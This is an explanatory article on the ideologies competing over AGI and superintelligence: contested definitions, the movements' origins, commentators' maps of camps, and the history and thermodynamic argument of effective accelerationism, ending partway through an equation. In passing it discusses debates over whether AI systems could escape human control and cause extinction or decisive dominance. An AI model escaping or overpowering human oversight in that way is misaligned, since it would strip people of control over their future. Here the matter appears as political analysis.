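# Political ideologies competing over the future of AI: who should govern artificial general intelligence, and how fast it should come

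## What is being fought over: advanced AI, the power to govern it, and the people who began the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A small number of companies, called frontier developers because they train the most capable models of the day, are openly trying to build one or both. Investors, elected officials, scientists, trade unionists and clergy now argue over whether to let them, how fast they should go and who should be in charge of the result. People's answers to these questions tend to go together. For example, people who want AI built quickly usually distrust regulators, while those who expect it to kill everyone usually want a government to step in. These sets of views are the ideologies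 that now compete over AI's future, and several of them go back to an internet mailing list of the 1990s.

### Two terms without settled meanings

The physicist Mark Gubrud coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on automated weapons production and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, a group of researchers coined it independently around 2001 while looking for a book title. "AI" had come to cover chess programs and spam filters, so Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested putting "general" in the middle. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Another participant in that discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development altogether.

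The term AGI caught on without an agreed definition. The Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the kind of test batteries that psychologists use on people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in business and teaching, defines it as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He finds the newest models "almost" there, with odd gaps. A system could meet one of these standards and fail another. It might do well on a psychologist's test battery while no employer could yet hand it a job, and Mollick's version leaves out most actual jobs by design. *AI Must Embrace Specialization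 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and instead judges a system by how quickly it adapts to new tasks.

Some of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of ability as the same thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could barely hold a conversation but would attempt almost anything. That is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks AGI arrived some years ago, when machines acquired language. He also says that many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence. Joscha Bach, a longtime AI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

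OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 brought the disagreement into the news. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that for him personally "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Tests would not have settled the matter, because Astra's results depended on how it was tested. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% under the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Two months later Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived too. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car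 able to drive itself in all conditions, a skill most teenagers learn in about 20 hours.

The definition of AGI also had financial consequences for a while. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, held exclusive rights to its technology only until OpenAI reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The programmer Simon Willison has traced how the test changed. Documents OpenAI gave investors tied AGI to about $100 billion in profit. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. In 2026 the two companies dropped the AGI clause and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, agreed on a licence through 2032 regardless of how far the technology advances.

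*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls AGI an "essentially contested concept", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's label for words, such as "democracy", that express approval and that rivals knowingly use in competing senses. More pointedly, it accuses DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer, of each circulating a definition that suits its own plans. The Microsoft episode lends this some support, since OpenAI had one definition for the public and a very different one for its investors. But the episode does not show that anyone chose the public definition for gain.

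Definitions of AGI and superintelligence matter outside the field mainly because policy needs a threshold. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence has to define it. Someone who believes AGI arrived in 2023 will not worry about a forecast of AGI in 2030, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over dates to such differences in definition. The remaining disagreement is about what machines will be able to do.

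### What there is to govern, and who might govern it

"Governing AI" covers at least five different things, and people who agree about one of them often part over the next.

- The pace of training. A developer makes a more capable model by training it, and someone could slow that work or cap it. On 30 November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.
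- Computing power. Training takes advanced chips and large data centres, both of which a state can see, tax, block or refuse to export.
- The release of models. A developer can keep a model on its own servers or publish its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Published weights let outside researchers find flaws and let anyone run the model cheaply. They also let anyone strip out its safety training, as CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* explains.
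- Liability, meaning who pays when a system does harm. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, at a discussion that Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported, thought existing liability law could address some specific harms. He thought it inadequate for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. After an extinction there is nobody left to sue.
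- Ownership of the gains. If machines do most paid work, the income goes to whoever owns them, unless somebody arranges otherwise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, accepts that widespread flourishing is not guaranteed and that a small group could end up holding the power.

There are five usual candidates for who should decide. Companies already make most of these choices by default. If the choices are left to markets, investors and customers make them through what they fund and buy. National governments can legislate, although in the United States there is a separate fight over federal preemption, a national law or order that would stop the states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. International bodies could set common standards if the countries that matter joined. The public might decide through elections, referendums, or some body that does not exist yet.

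It is easier to name candidates to govern advanced AI than to give them the means to do it. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI endorsed three different governors without proposing a means of enforcement for any of them. In 2023 its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this. In September 2026 Altman asked the UN Security Council for standards that countries would share. The November proposal relied on the developers themselves. Constantin notes that it did not specify where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

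### Ideology, as distinct from a policy or a tribe

An ideology, as the word is used here, combines a diagnosis of the present, a ranking of values and a view on who should hold power. A view about only one of these matters is not enough. Many people in Washington want to "beat China", for example, but they use the phrase to argue both for selling chips abroad and for refusing to. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen does have an ideology. He thinks a long campaign of demoralisation is holding technology back, he ranks progress very high because he believes people die when it is delayed, and he wants builders to be free of the people who would restrain them. The British technology thinker Rachel Coldicutt has one too. In 2023 she organised a meeting on communities, transparency and power because the UK government's AI summit had pushed those subjects to its fringe. The meeting's participants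 wanted AI to work "for eight billion people, not eight billionaires".

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen prefers the word "tribe", which requires fellowship and some common infrastructure, such as events, funders and forums, as well as shared beliefs. By his test, the position that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, is not a tribe because nobody hosts conferences or lobbies for it, though it can still be an ideology. The distinction is useful because how well a position is organised is separate from its merits, and the best-organised camps in this dispute had a head start of two decades.

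### The Extropians and their heirs

The head start began in 1993, when the science fiction novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that people would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. AI would then improve itself, and ordinary human history would end. He called this the Singularity. Around 1995 an email list called the Extropians attracted people who looked forward to it and wanted to remove political, biological and psychological limits on human life. Its members included Legg, a teenage Yudkowsky, and Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*.

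The mood was cheerful. Justen quotes Yudkowsky in about 1998 calling "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" the interim meaning of life. By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he eventually wanted everyone to stop developing advanced AI.

Despite his worry, he helped people who were trying to build AGI. In 2010, at a party after a conference on the Singularity, he introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis, the founders of DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in 2015, in part to prevent what they called an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. In 2021 seven senior OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety. Fear of AGI therefore helped create three of the companies now racing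 to build it.

Yudkowsky's writing also produced the rationalist community, which gathered around his blog and then the website LessWrong. Rationalists try to reason more clearly by correcting for known biases and putting probabilities on their beliefs. They took AGI seriously years before universities or governments did, and many people who later ran AI companies read their work.

Effective altruism began separately, among philosophers in Oxford, as an attempt to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its followers first gave to charities that help the very poor, and many still do. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found the organisation, published a severe criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and then slowly changed his mind. Coefficient Giving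 has given more than $530 million to work on AI risk since 2016. That figure comes from Justen, who discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the journalism centre where he works.

Many effective altruists moved from malaria to AI because of longtermism, the view that the welfare of people who may live in the distant future counts heavily in what we ought to do now. If they could vastly outnumber us, even a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal. An account in the British magazine Prospect gives the standard reply, that people are bad at solving problems far from their own experience, as the failures of international development suggest. Some critics go further and treat all three movements and the Extropians as a single bundle.

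Despite their shared origin, these groups differ politically. People around Yudkowsky tend to regard Anthropic as hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. People around Coefficient Giving more often see it as a cautious developer whose position at the frontier makes other developers behave better.

The enthusiasts' line of descent is looser than the alarmists', because the evidence for it is mostly a similarity of ideas, without identifiable people who carried them from one decade to the next. Effective accelerationism, the online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, appeared in late 2022, and its founder spoke of spreading intelligence to the stars in terms similar to the Extropians'. Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a hostile but well-informed essay, traces both camps to Vinge.

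### From the 2023 letters to the 2026 elections

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, took this argument out of the forums. The main dates since then are few.

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky answered in *Time* that a pause was not enough.
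- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible.
- November 2023: the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed Altman, who returned within days. Prospect presented the affair as a contest between believers in AI doom and accelerationists. Farrell, writing that year, put it down to clashes over "AI risk, money and power", and only "reportedly", which is the safer reading.
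- 2025: Donald Trump returned to the White House with the support of the tech right, the technology investors and executives who had allied themselves with American conservatives. His populist followers distrusted them, and the two groups were soon fighting over whether states could regulate AI.
- November 2026: Democrats won control of Congress in midterm elections that Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, counted as partly a revolt against data centres, although one Republican pollster found that AI had driven only 1% of votes.

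## How commentators map the political spectrum on AGI

Most commentators sort the participants in this debate into camps, and the simplest version has two. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, much of the criticism came from researchers who also worried about AI, but about biased software and exploited workers rather than extinction. Commentators began to speak of "AI ethics" against "AI safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes both stereotypes at length in order to dispute them. The two groups do disagree about one major factual question, how likely AI systems are to escape human control. They also rank values differently, with safety researchers leaning utilitarian and giving weight to future generations, while ethics researchers put people who are already badly off first. But both groups distrust the technology companies,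 want regulation and support many of the same proposals.

Bristow and colleagues also think the two-camp picture is harmful. Political scientists speak of ideological sorting when people who agree on one question also agree on the others. Sorting makes conflicts worse because it leaves fewer people with mixed views, whom both sides might have believed. Publishing a map of camps may add to sorting, since readers learn from it which opinions are supposed to go with their own. Justen saw this problem and ended his guide to the AI tribes by asking readers not to join one.

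Most later commentators describe more than two camps. They still disagree with one another, mainly because they ask different questions about the people they are sorting.

### Sorting by who should hold power

*Political Ideologies for the 21st Century* (Weyl, 2022) takes its three camps, Corporate Libertarianism, Synthetic Technocracy and Digital Democracy, from the future governments players can choose in an expansion of the strategy game Civilization VI. Weyl, an economist, gave each camp its values, heroes and favourite novels, and a "site of sovereignty", the place where legitimate power is supposed to lie. Corporate Libertarians locate it in individuals, firms and close-knit communities. Synthetic Technocrats expect AGI within decades, treat its dangers and the division of its wealth as technical problems, and leave sovereignty with nation states or with humanity as a whole. Digital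 Democrats spread sovereignty over many overlapping groups, old and new.

Weyl tried to describe each camp as its own members would, and he warns that most people fall somewhere between the three. He is open about being a Digital Democrat, and his allegiance still shows in his account. He names 20 leading figures for his own camp, including himself, compared with 11 for the technocrats and six for the libertarians. He also puts the libertarians on the right, the technocrats on the "pro-tech left" and his own camp in the "broad center".

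Weyl's map is also dated. He drew it nine months before ChatGPT came out, and it has no camp for people who want AI development stopped. He listed Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, among the politicians closest to Corporate Libertarianism. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, which finds three camps on the American right alone, instead counts Hawley among the populists who want constraints on AI.

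Four years later, Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted six camps: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists (from Trump's own movement) and Pragmatists. Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, wrote the guide for people who need to know who is funding what, and revised it in the week of the 2026 midterms. She complains that one tracker of campaign money has only two labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" label covers money from both Anthropic and teachers' unions, although Anthropic wants binding rules for frontier developers and the unions' group wants to make AI money a liability for any candidate who takes it.

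An earlier edition of the guide, Gage's *The AI Factions*, has a glossary useful for reading almost anything on the subject. "Safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, and people on the Tech Right hear it as an excuse for rules that shield large companies from competition. "Democratize AI" can mean freeing open-source models from regulation or putting AI under public ownership. In the same edition, Gage observes that the AI Populists start from who has power, while the other five factions start from what AI is. This describes the populists well, but it creates a problem for the map, because if the factions answer different questions, one person can consistently belong to two of them. Someone could expect superintelligence and also think that a few rich men should not own it. Gage does not side with the populists, though theirs is the only faction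 to get a separate section.

### Sorting by what people fear or expect

Other commentators start with the dangers of AI. In 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sorted people by their vocabulary in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security. They call people who talk about safety "doomsayers", those who talk about ethics or integrity "reformers", and those who talk about national security or competition "warriors". Schneier and Sanders think the real contest is over resources and control. They agree with the reformers about present harms and want a publicly run AI project to keep AI companies in check.

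They judge the factions by different standards. They ask whether the reformers' complaints are true, and find them well documented, but they mostly examine the motives of the doomsayers and the "warriors". They connect the doomsayers with the convicted cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried and with Musk's reported views on who should have children, neither of which bears on whether an AI system could escape control. Their only response to that question is a remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that we would see the danger coming and have time to change course. The "warriors" category is also very mixed. It includes officials with sincere worries about China, defence contractors, Altman lobbying for regulation, and the investor Reid Hoffman, who calls for acceleration.

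Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, took more care over method. They borrowed from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a publicly shared vision of the good society that technology is supposed to bring. For each of three camps they chose one manifesto:

- existential-risk proponents: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded;
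- accelerationists: Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*;
- critical AI scholars: the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models ended her time at Google.

They then read each text on four dimensions: the future it pictures, who wins and loses in it, what science and technology are for, and how much people can still change the outcome. On the last, they argue that all three texts present the future as nearly settled unless people adopt the one remedy each text offers, whether that is MIRI's global "off switch", Andreessen's free markets or DAIR's community-led research.

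This seems overstated. A claim that things will go badly if nobody acts is a conditional prediction, and almost every campaigner makes one. DAIR's text also fits poorly with the other two. It mostly explains how an institute should conduct research, including paying the people who take part, and it is hard to find a theory of history in it. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the limits of their study. They sorted by risk because they were studying the governance of risk, they leave a full taxonomy to others, and they do not claim to know how any of these visions reaches policymakers. They belong to none of their three camps and recommend "pragmatism", meaning that rules should be judged by their observed results.

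*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, offers the map with the clearest logic. It sorts experts by forecast, and two questions are enough to reproduce its categories: whether superintelligence will arrive and overturn the existing order, and, if so, whether its makers will be able to control it. Those who answer yes to both hold the dominance doctrine, which says that whoever builds superintelligence first can disarm everyone else. Those who answer yes only to the first hold the extinction doctrine. The paper puts everyone who answers no to the first question under the replacement doctrine, which says that AI will take over much human work but leave states and markets recognisable.

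Amadori and Miotti work for ControlAI, a London group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Behrens and Alfour work for Conjecture, an AI company whose leaders also fear superintelligence. They explain the dominance doctrine fairly, but they call people who see AI as an ordinary technological race "heedless or even dismissive" of the ambition to build superintelligence. The replacement doctrine is also the weakest part of their scheme. It groups LeCun, who puts the risk of extinction at zero, with Altman and Amodei, who foresee machines doing nearly all paid work. Amodei appears under all three doctrines. Amadori and colleagues cite him for the idea that a lead in AI tends to grow, list his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, and use his essay on AI's benefits to illustrate replacement. They admit that many experts hedge, and name only Yudkowsky, LeCun and the former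 OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as fitting one doctrine relatively well.

### Up and down instead of left and right

Another proposal replaces camps with a new axis. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces it to the futurist FM-2030, formerly F. M. Esfandiary. In a 1973 manifesto, FM-2030 called himself an "Up-Winger", someone who accepts no human limit as permanent, including death. He considered both left and right "down" because they try only to improve life within its limits. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later turned this into a choice about present policy, with people who welcome technological risk at the top and people who favour precaution and the environment at the bottom. Thomas openly sides with the "down" position.

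The most developed version, the political scientist Dan Zimmer's *A New Political Compass*, sorts people by what they think life is. Some see life as a way of processing information, which could run on silicon and spread to the stars, and for them the chief virtue is intelligence. Others see a web of interdependent systems that needs balance, and they most value wisdom about limits. Zimmer's seven-step scale puts effective accelerationism at "Far Up", green parties that want the economy to stop growing at "Down", and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement at "Far Down". He fears both ends, because people at either can come to regard human beings as dispensable, and he hopes for coalitions in the middle. He places the Berggruen Institute, which owns Noema, the magazine that published him, in that middle.

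Zimmer claims less than Noema's headline text, which declares left and right obsolete. His axis covers only people who have moved their loyalty from humanity to life in general, and it can be used alongside the left-right axis. A trade unionist who opposes AI because it takes jobs has no place on it. The axis is also not much use for sorting views on how fast AGI should come, since Zimmer puts the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause, one step away from effective accelerationism. Unlike the other maps, though, it shows that some of the fiercest opponents in this dispute want much the same distant future and disagree about the odds of surviving the transition to it.

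### Four people, six maps

The table shows where each map places Andreessen, Altman, Yudkowsky and Gebru, which makes the differences between the maps easier to see. Brackets mark placements inferred from how the mapmaker defines the camps.

| Map | Sorts by | Andreessen | Altman | Yudkowsky | Gebru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weyl | where power should lie | Corporate Libertarianism | Synthetic Technocracy | Synthetic Technocracy | no place |
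| Schneier on Security | vocabulary and motive | (warriors) | warriors | (doomsayers) | reformers |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | view of risk | accelerationists | no place | existential risk, through MIRI | critical AI, through DAIR |
| Amadori and colleagues | forecast | replacement | replacement | extinction | (replacement) |
| Gage | belief, money and power | Tech Right | (unclear) | AI Safety | (AI Ethics) |
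| Zimmer | what life is | Up | (Up) | Up | (off the axis) |

Yudkowsky's place on the map depends on the question being asked. Weyl asked who ought to solve the problem of AGI, and in 2022 it was reasonable to answer that Altman and Yudkowsky both looked to technically minded people. Sorting by risk separates them, because Altman is building the technology that Yudkowsky expects to kill everybody. Zimmer's placement has a further weakness, because he supports it with an old remark of Yudkowsky's, that our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than ourselves, which Yudkowsky stopped arguing for long ago. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separates "effective altruists", who fund work on AI risk, from "safetyists", who research it and campaign. It lists Yudkowsky with the effective altruists, although he has campaigned for longer than almost anyone.

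Altman's place on the spectrum varies most from one commentator to another. Weyl focuses on his expectation of AGI and his faith in technical solutions, while Schneier and Sanders focus on his lobbying and suspect him of wanting rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Amadori and colleagues draw on his essays, in which the economy survives the end of most jobs, but they also count the 2023 statement on extinction, which he signed, as evidence for the extinction doctrine. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news guide to the competing camps, puts OpenAI under Altman in a cautious middle because the company talks about the dangers while speeding up development.

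People at OpenAI, Altman's company, have given money to groups in different camps. According to Gage, its president, Brockman, is a main funder of the Tech Right's election network. OpenAI staff have given to a group allied with AI Safety, and one employee was the largest single donor to a group that Gage counts with the AI Populists.

Gebru is the easiest to place on maps that have a camp for her. The maps of Weyl and of Amadori and colleagues have no camp for someone who thinks AGI is the wrong thing to argue about. She falls under "replacement", beside Andreessen, only because she expects neither domination nor extinction.

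### Letting software draw the map

Deriving the camps from data might reduce the influence of a commentator's own camp on the map. Two researchers writing for effective altruists tried this. One of them picked about 50 Twitter accounts that he considered serious about AI, found more by looking at who follows whom, and ranked the results by influence. An AI model scored each account for how much good discussion of AI it contained. He removed organisations and anyone with over 300,000 followers. He then collected up to 1,000 recent posts from each of the top 740 or so accounts, about 400,000 posts in all, had an AI model summarise each person's views, and grouped the summaries.

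Five clusters emerged: a "pragmatic safety establishment", people who expect doom by default, "capability maximizers" who want to build AGI by making models ever larger, advocates of open-source AI, and sceptics who think the current approach will not lead to AGI. The open-source cluster is a useful addition, since most of the hand-drawn maps group it with the accelerationists. But the mapmaker's own taste still shaped the network, because he chose the first 50 accounts and people tend to follow those they find worth reading. The limit on followers excludes Altman. There were no clusters of populists, trade unionists or clergy, which is unsurprising in a network of AI specialists on Twitter.

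His colleague looked outside that circle by comparing Bluesky, as a stand-in for the American left, with Truth Social, as a stand-in for the right. The initial collection held about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social. An AI model extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts from each platform, then looked for topics on which both sides had plenty to say. It listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, though some repeat one another and some rest on sarcastic posts that the model took literally.

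The headline finding was that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, against 15% on Truth Social. According to a commenter, however, the accompanying chart seemed to show that 64% of Bluesky claims were *somewhat* negative and 15% *very* negative, and that Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. Someone replying in the discussion conceded that the work was quick and exploratory and that the Truth Social data were poor, but maintained that hardly anyone on Bluesky had anything good to say about AI. That may well be right, but the percentages are not reliable enough to repeat.

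### What a short list of camps hides

Maps with three camps are easy to remember, but one camp usually ends up holding the views that don't fit the other two. "Warriors" and "replacement" are both camps of this kind, and so is the cautious middle in the news guide. The maps also fail to separate what people fear from what they propose to do about it. Amodei and Yudkowsky both think AI might kill everyone, but Amodei concludes that careful people should be at the frontier, and Yudkowsky that nobody should be. In a political dispute, this difference is larger than most of those the maps record, and putting both men in a camp called "doomsayers" hides it.

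The software designer Ango uses five scales instead of camps: whether AI is good or bad on balance, whether AGI is near or far, whether it would improve itself slowly or fast, whether control should be central or dispersed, and whether AI ought to serve humanity, succeed it or be something like a god. Even with just two settings on each of the first four scales and three on the last, there are 48 possible positions. The scales reflect how individuals think better than camps do, but they are less helpful for politics because they do not show which positions people have organised around.

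Voters divide differently again. City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence* describes work by the polling firm Echelon Insights, which grouped Americans by their views on 13 industries and found seven "tribes". Enthusiasts for nearly every new technology make up 13% of the electorate. The largest tribe, at 18%, is "Passive Youth", which appears on no commentator's map of AI ideologies. City Journal's aim in reporting this is to assemble a majority in favour of AI.

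### Seven positions

Several of the camps above are not ideologies in the full sense. Effective altruism is a network whose members disagree about whether to build AGI at all. The tech right is an alliance of people who want fast AI development for somewhat different reasons. Gage's Pragmatists shape the text of bills. Expecting doom is a forecast, and people who share it can still disagree about what to do.

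The remaining views can be sorted into seven positions by asking whether AGI is a sensible thing to organise policy around and, if it is, whether anyone may build superintelligence now and who should be in charge.

- The AGI-sceptic answers no to the first question. DAIR's critics of present harms belong here, as do people who regard AI as a normal technology, though they reject the frame for different reasons.
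- The prohibitionist takes superintelligence seriously and would ban it, at least until it is shown to be safe and the public agrees. This is the part of the extinction camp that draws Yudkowsky's conclusion.
- The accelerationist would build as fast as possible and leave the steering to markets and builders. Nearly every map has this camp under some name.
- The technocratic position gives the pace and the rules to people with technical expertise. It is Weyl's Synthetic Technocracy without those who have since decided that no expert can make the thing safe.
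- National primacy gives the decision to one's own state, because whoever leads will gain decisive power. It joins the dominance doctrine to the sincere half of the "warriors". Justen does not count China hawks as a tribe, but the position is coherent all the same.
- The populist objects to a small elite imposing AI on everyone else. Gage has two populist factions, of left and right. They share this diagnosis and differ over remedies.
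- The pluralist would spread power over AI among many communities, institutions and users. This is Weyl's own camp, and some advocates of open-source models are close to it.

These questions sort ideas more neatly than people. The populist can answer the first two either way, and someone may hold two positions at once. Andreessen is an accelerationist, but the election network he funds also makes the national-primacy argument that regulation helps China. Yudkowsky is a prohibitionist, and Gebru is an AGI-sceptic. Altman fits best among the technocrats based on his proposals for shared standards and agreed limits, but less well based on what his company's president funds.

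## Accelerationists: build as fast as possible and let markets steer

The central idea of accelerationism is older than the AI movement and began on the French left. Its meaning changed a good deal as it passed to a group of academics in the English Midlands, and later to a physicist with an anonymous Twitter account and one of California's best-known investors.

### From *Anti-Oedipus* to the investors

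In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari argued that capitalism dissolves the customs and loyalties that used to tell people what to want, then imposes new restraints by turning whatever it has freed into something for sale. Some radicals of the time advised poor countries to leave the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary course was to go the other way and push the dissolution further. They borrowed Nietzsche's phrase for this, "accelerate the process".

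Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, kept the idea of accelerating capitalism but dropped the goal of revolution. In the 1990s he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective of staff and students who mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. They imagined capitalism remaking itself until AI surpassed and eliminated humanity, and they did not intend this as a warning. Mark Fisher, one of the members, later wrote that the group celebrated "the irrelevance of human agency". The group broke up in the early 2000s after Land had a breakdown. He moved to China and began to argue for replacing democracies with states run by chief executives.

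The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the name "accelerationism" in 2010, in a book that attacked the idea. A left-wing branch followed, led by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who thought capitalism had stagnated and wanted to take over its technology, automate work and move beyond it. *Critique of Accelerationism*, a set of notes on an article by Michael Gardiner, quotes their wish to proceed "not blindly, but in a rationally-directed, 'navigational' sense". They share little beyond the name with Nick Land, who thought nobody was steering, or with today's AI accelerationists, who think no government should. Far-right extremists use the same word for a separate idea, violence meant to bring down society and found a white ethnostate.

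In May 2022 a Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account in The New Atlantis, calls the movement an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. According to *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, by the investor Joe Lonsdale, Verdon led quantum deep learning at Google X before founding Extropic, a computing start-up. Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, had set out the movement's reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The text is a set of quickly written bullet points, but it is still the fullest statement of e/acc's argument from physics.

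Marc Andreessen made the movement famous, and perhaps respectable. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) ends with a list of "patron saints", with Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top and Land further down. Andreessen took the term "techno-capital machine", meaning technology and markets working together, from Land. He writes that the machine "works for us", whereas Land thought it would eventually have no use for people.

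### Growth, energy and the builder

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that because populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, it has to come from technology. He wants intelligence and energy to become so cheap that physical goods cost about as much as pencils, and he thinks the world could hold 50 billion people. He admires people who build things and take risks on their own judgement. He rejects a universal basic income because people who live on one would become "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and they include bureaucracy, the worldview of the credentialed expert and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good reason to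 think it safe.

Marc Andreessen says his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disagrees on both counts in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is plainly right about the politics, since a manifesto against statism, central planning and socialism takes a side.

Energy is the best test of the charge of utopianism, because Andreessen gives a number. He wants everyone to use as much energy as Americans do now and then a thousand times more, and he expects nuclear fission and fusion to provide it. An average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts. Eight billion people at a thousand times that rate would use about 72,000 terawatts, or two-fifths of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, warming the planet by tens of degrees. The target makes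 sense only if most of the growth happens off Earth. Verdon accepts this, and Andreessen may too, since he expects our descendants to live among the stars.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation". Matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and gives it off as heat, which increases entropy, roughly the disorder of its surroundings. Their argument then runs as follows:

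1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Living things do this, and copies of them do more of it, which is why life replicates and evolves.
3. Intelligence speeds the process up, because a creature that notices patterns finds more resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds. Capitalism sends resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
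5. Larger and smarter civilisations therefore lie in the direction nature already favours, and people should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

Verdon measures success on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

The physics is real, but the first step claims more than it supports. The two writers rely on a family of results that compare how likely a process is to run forwards and how likely it is to run in reverse. In simplified form:

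P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

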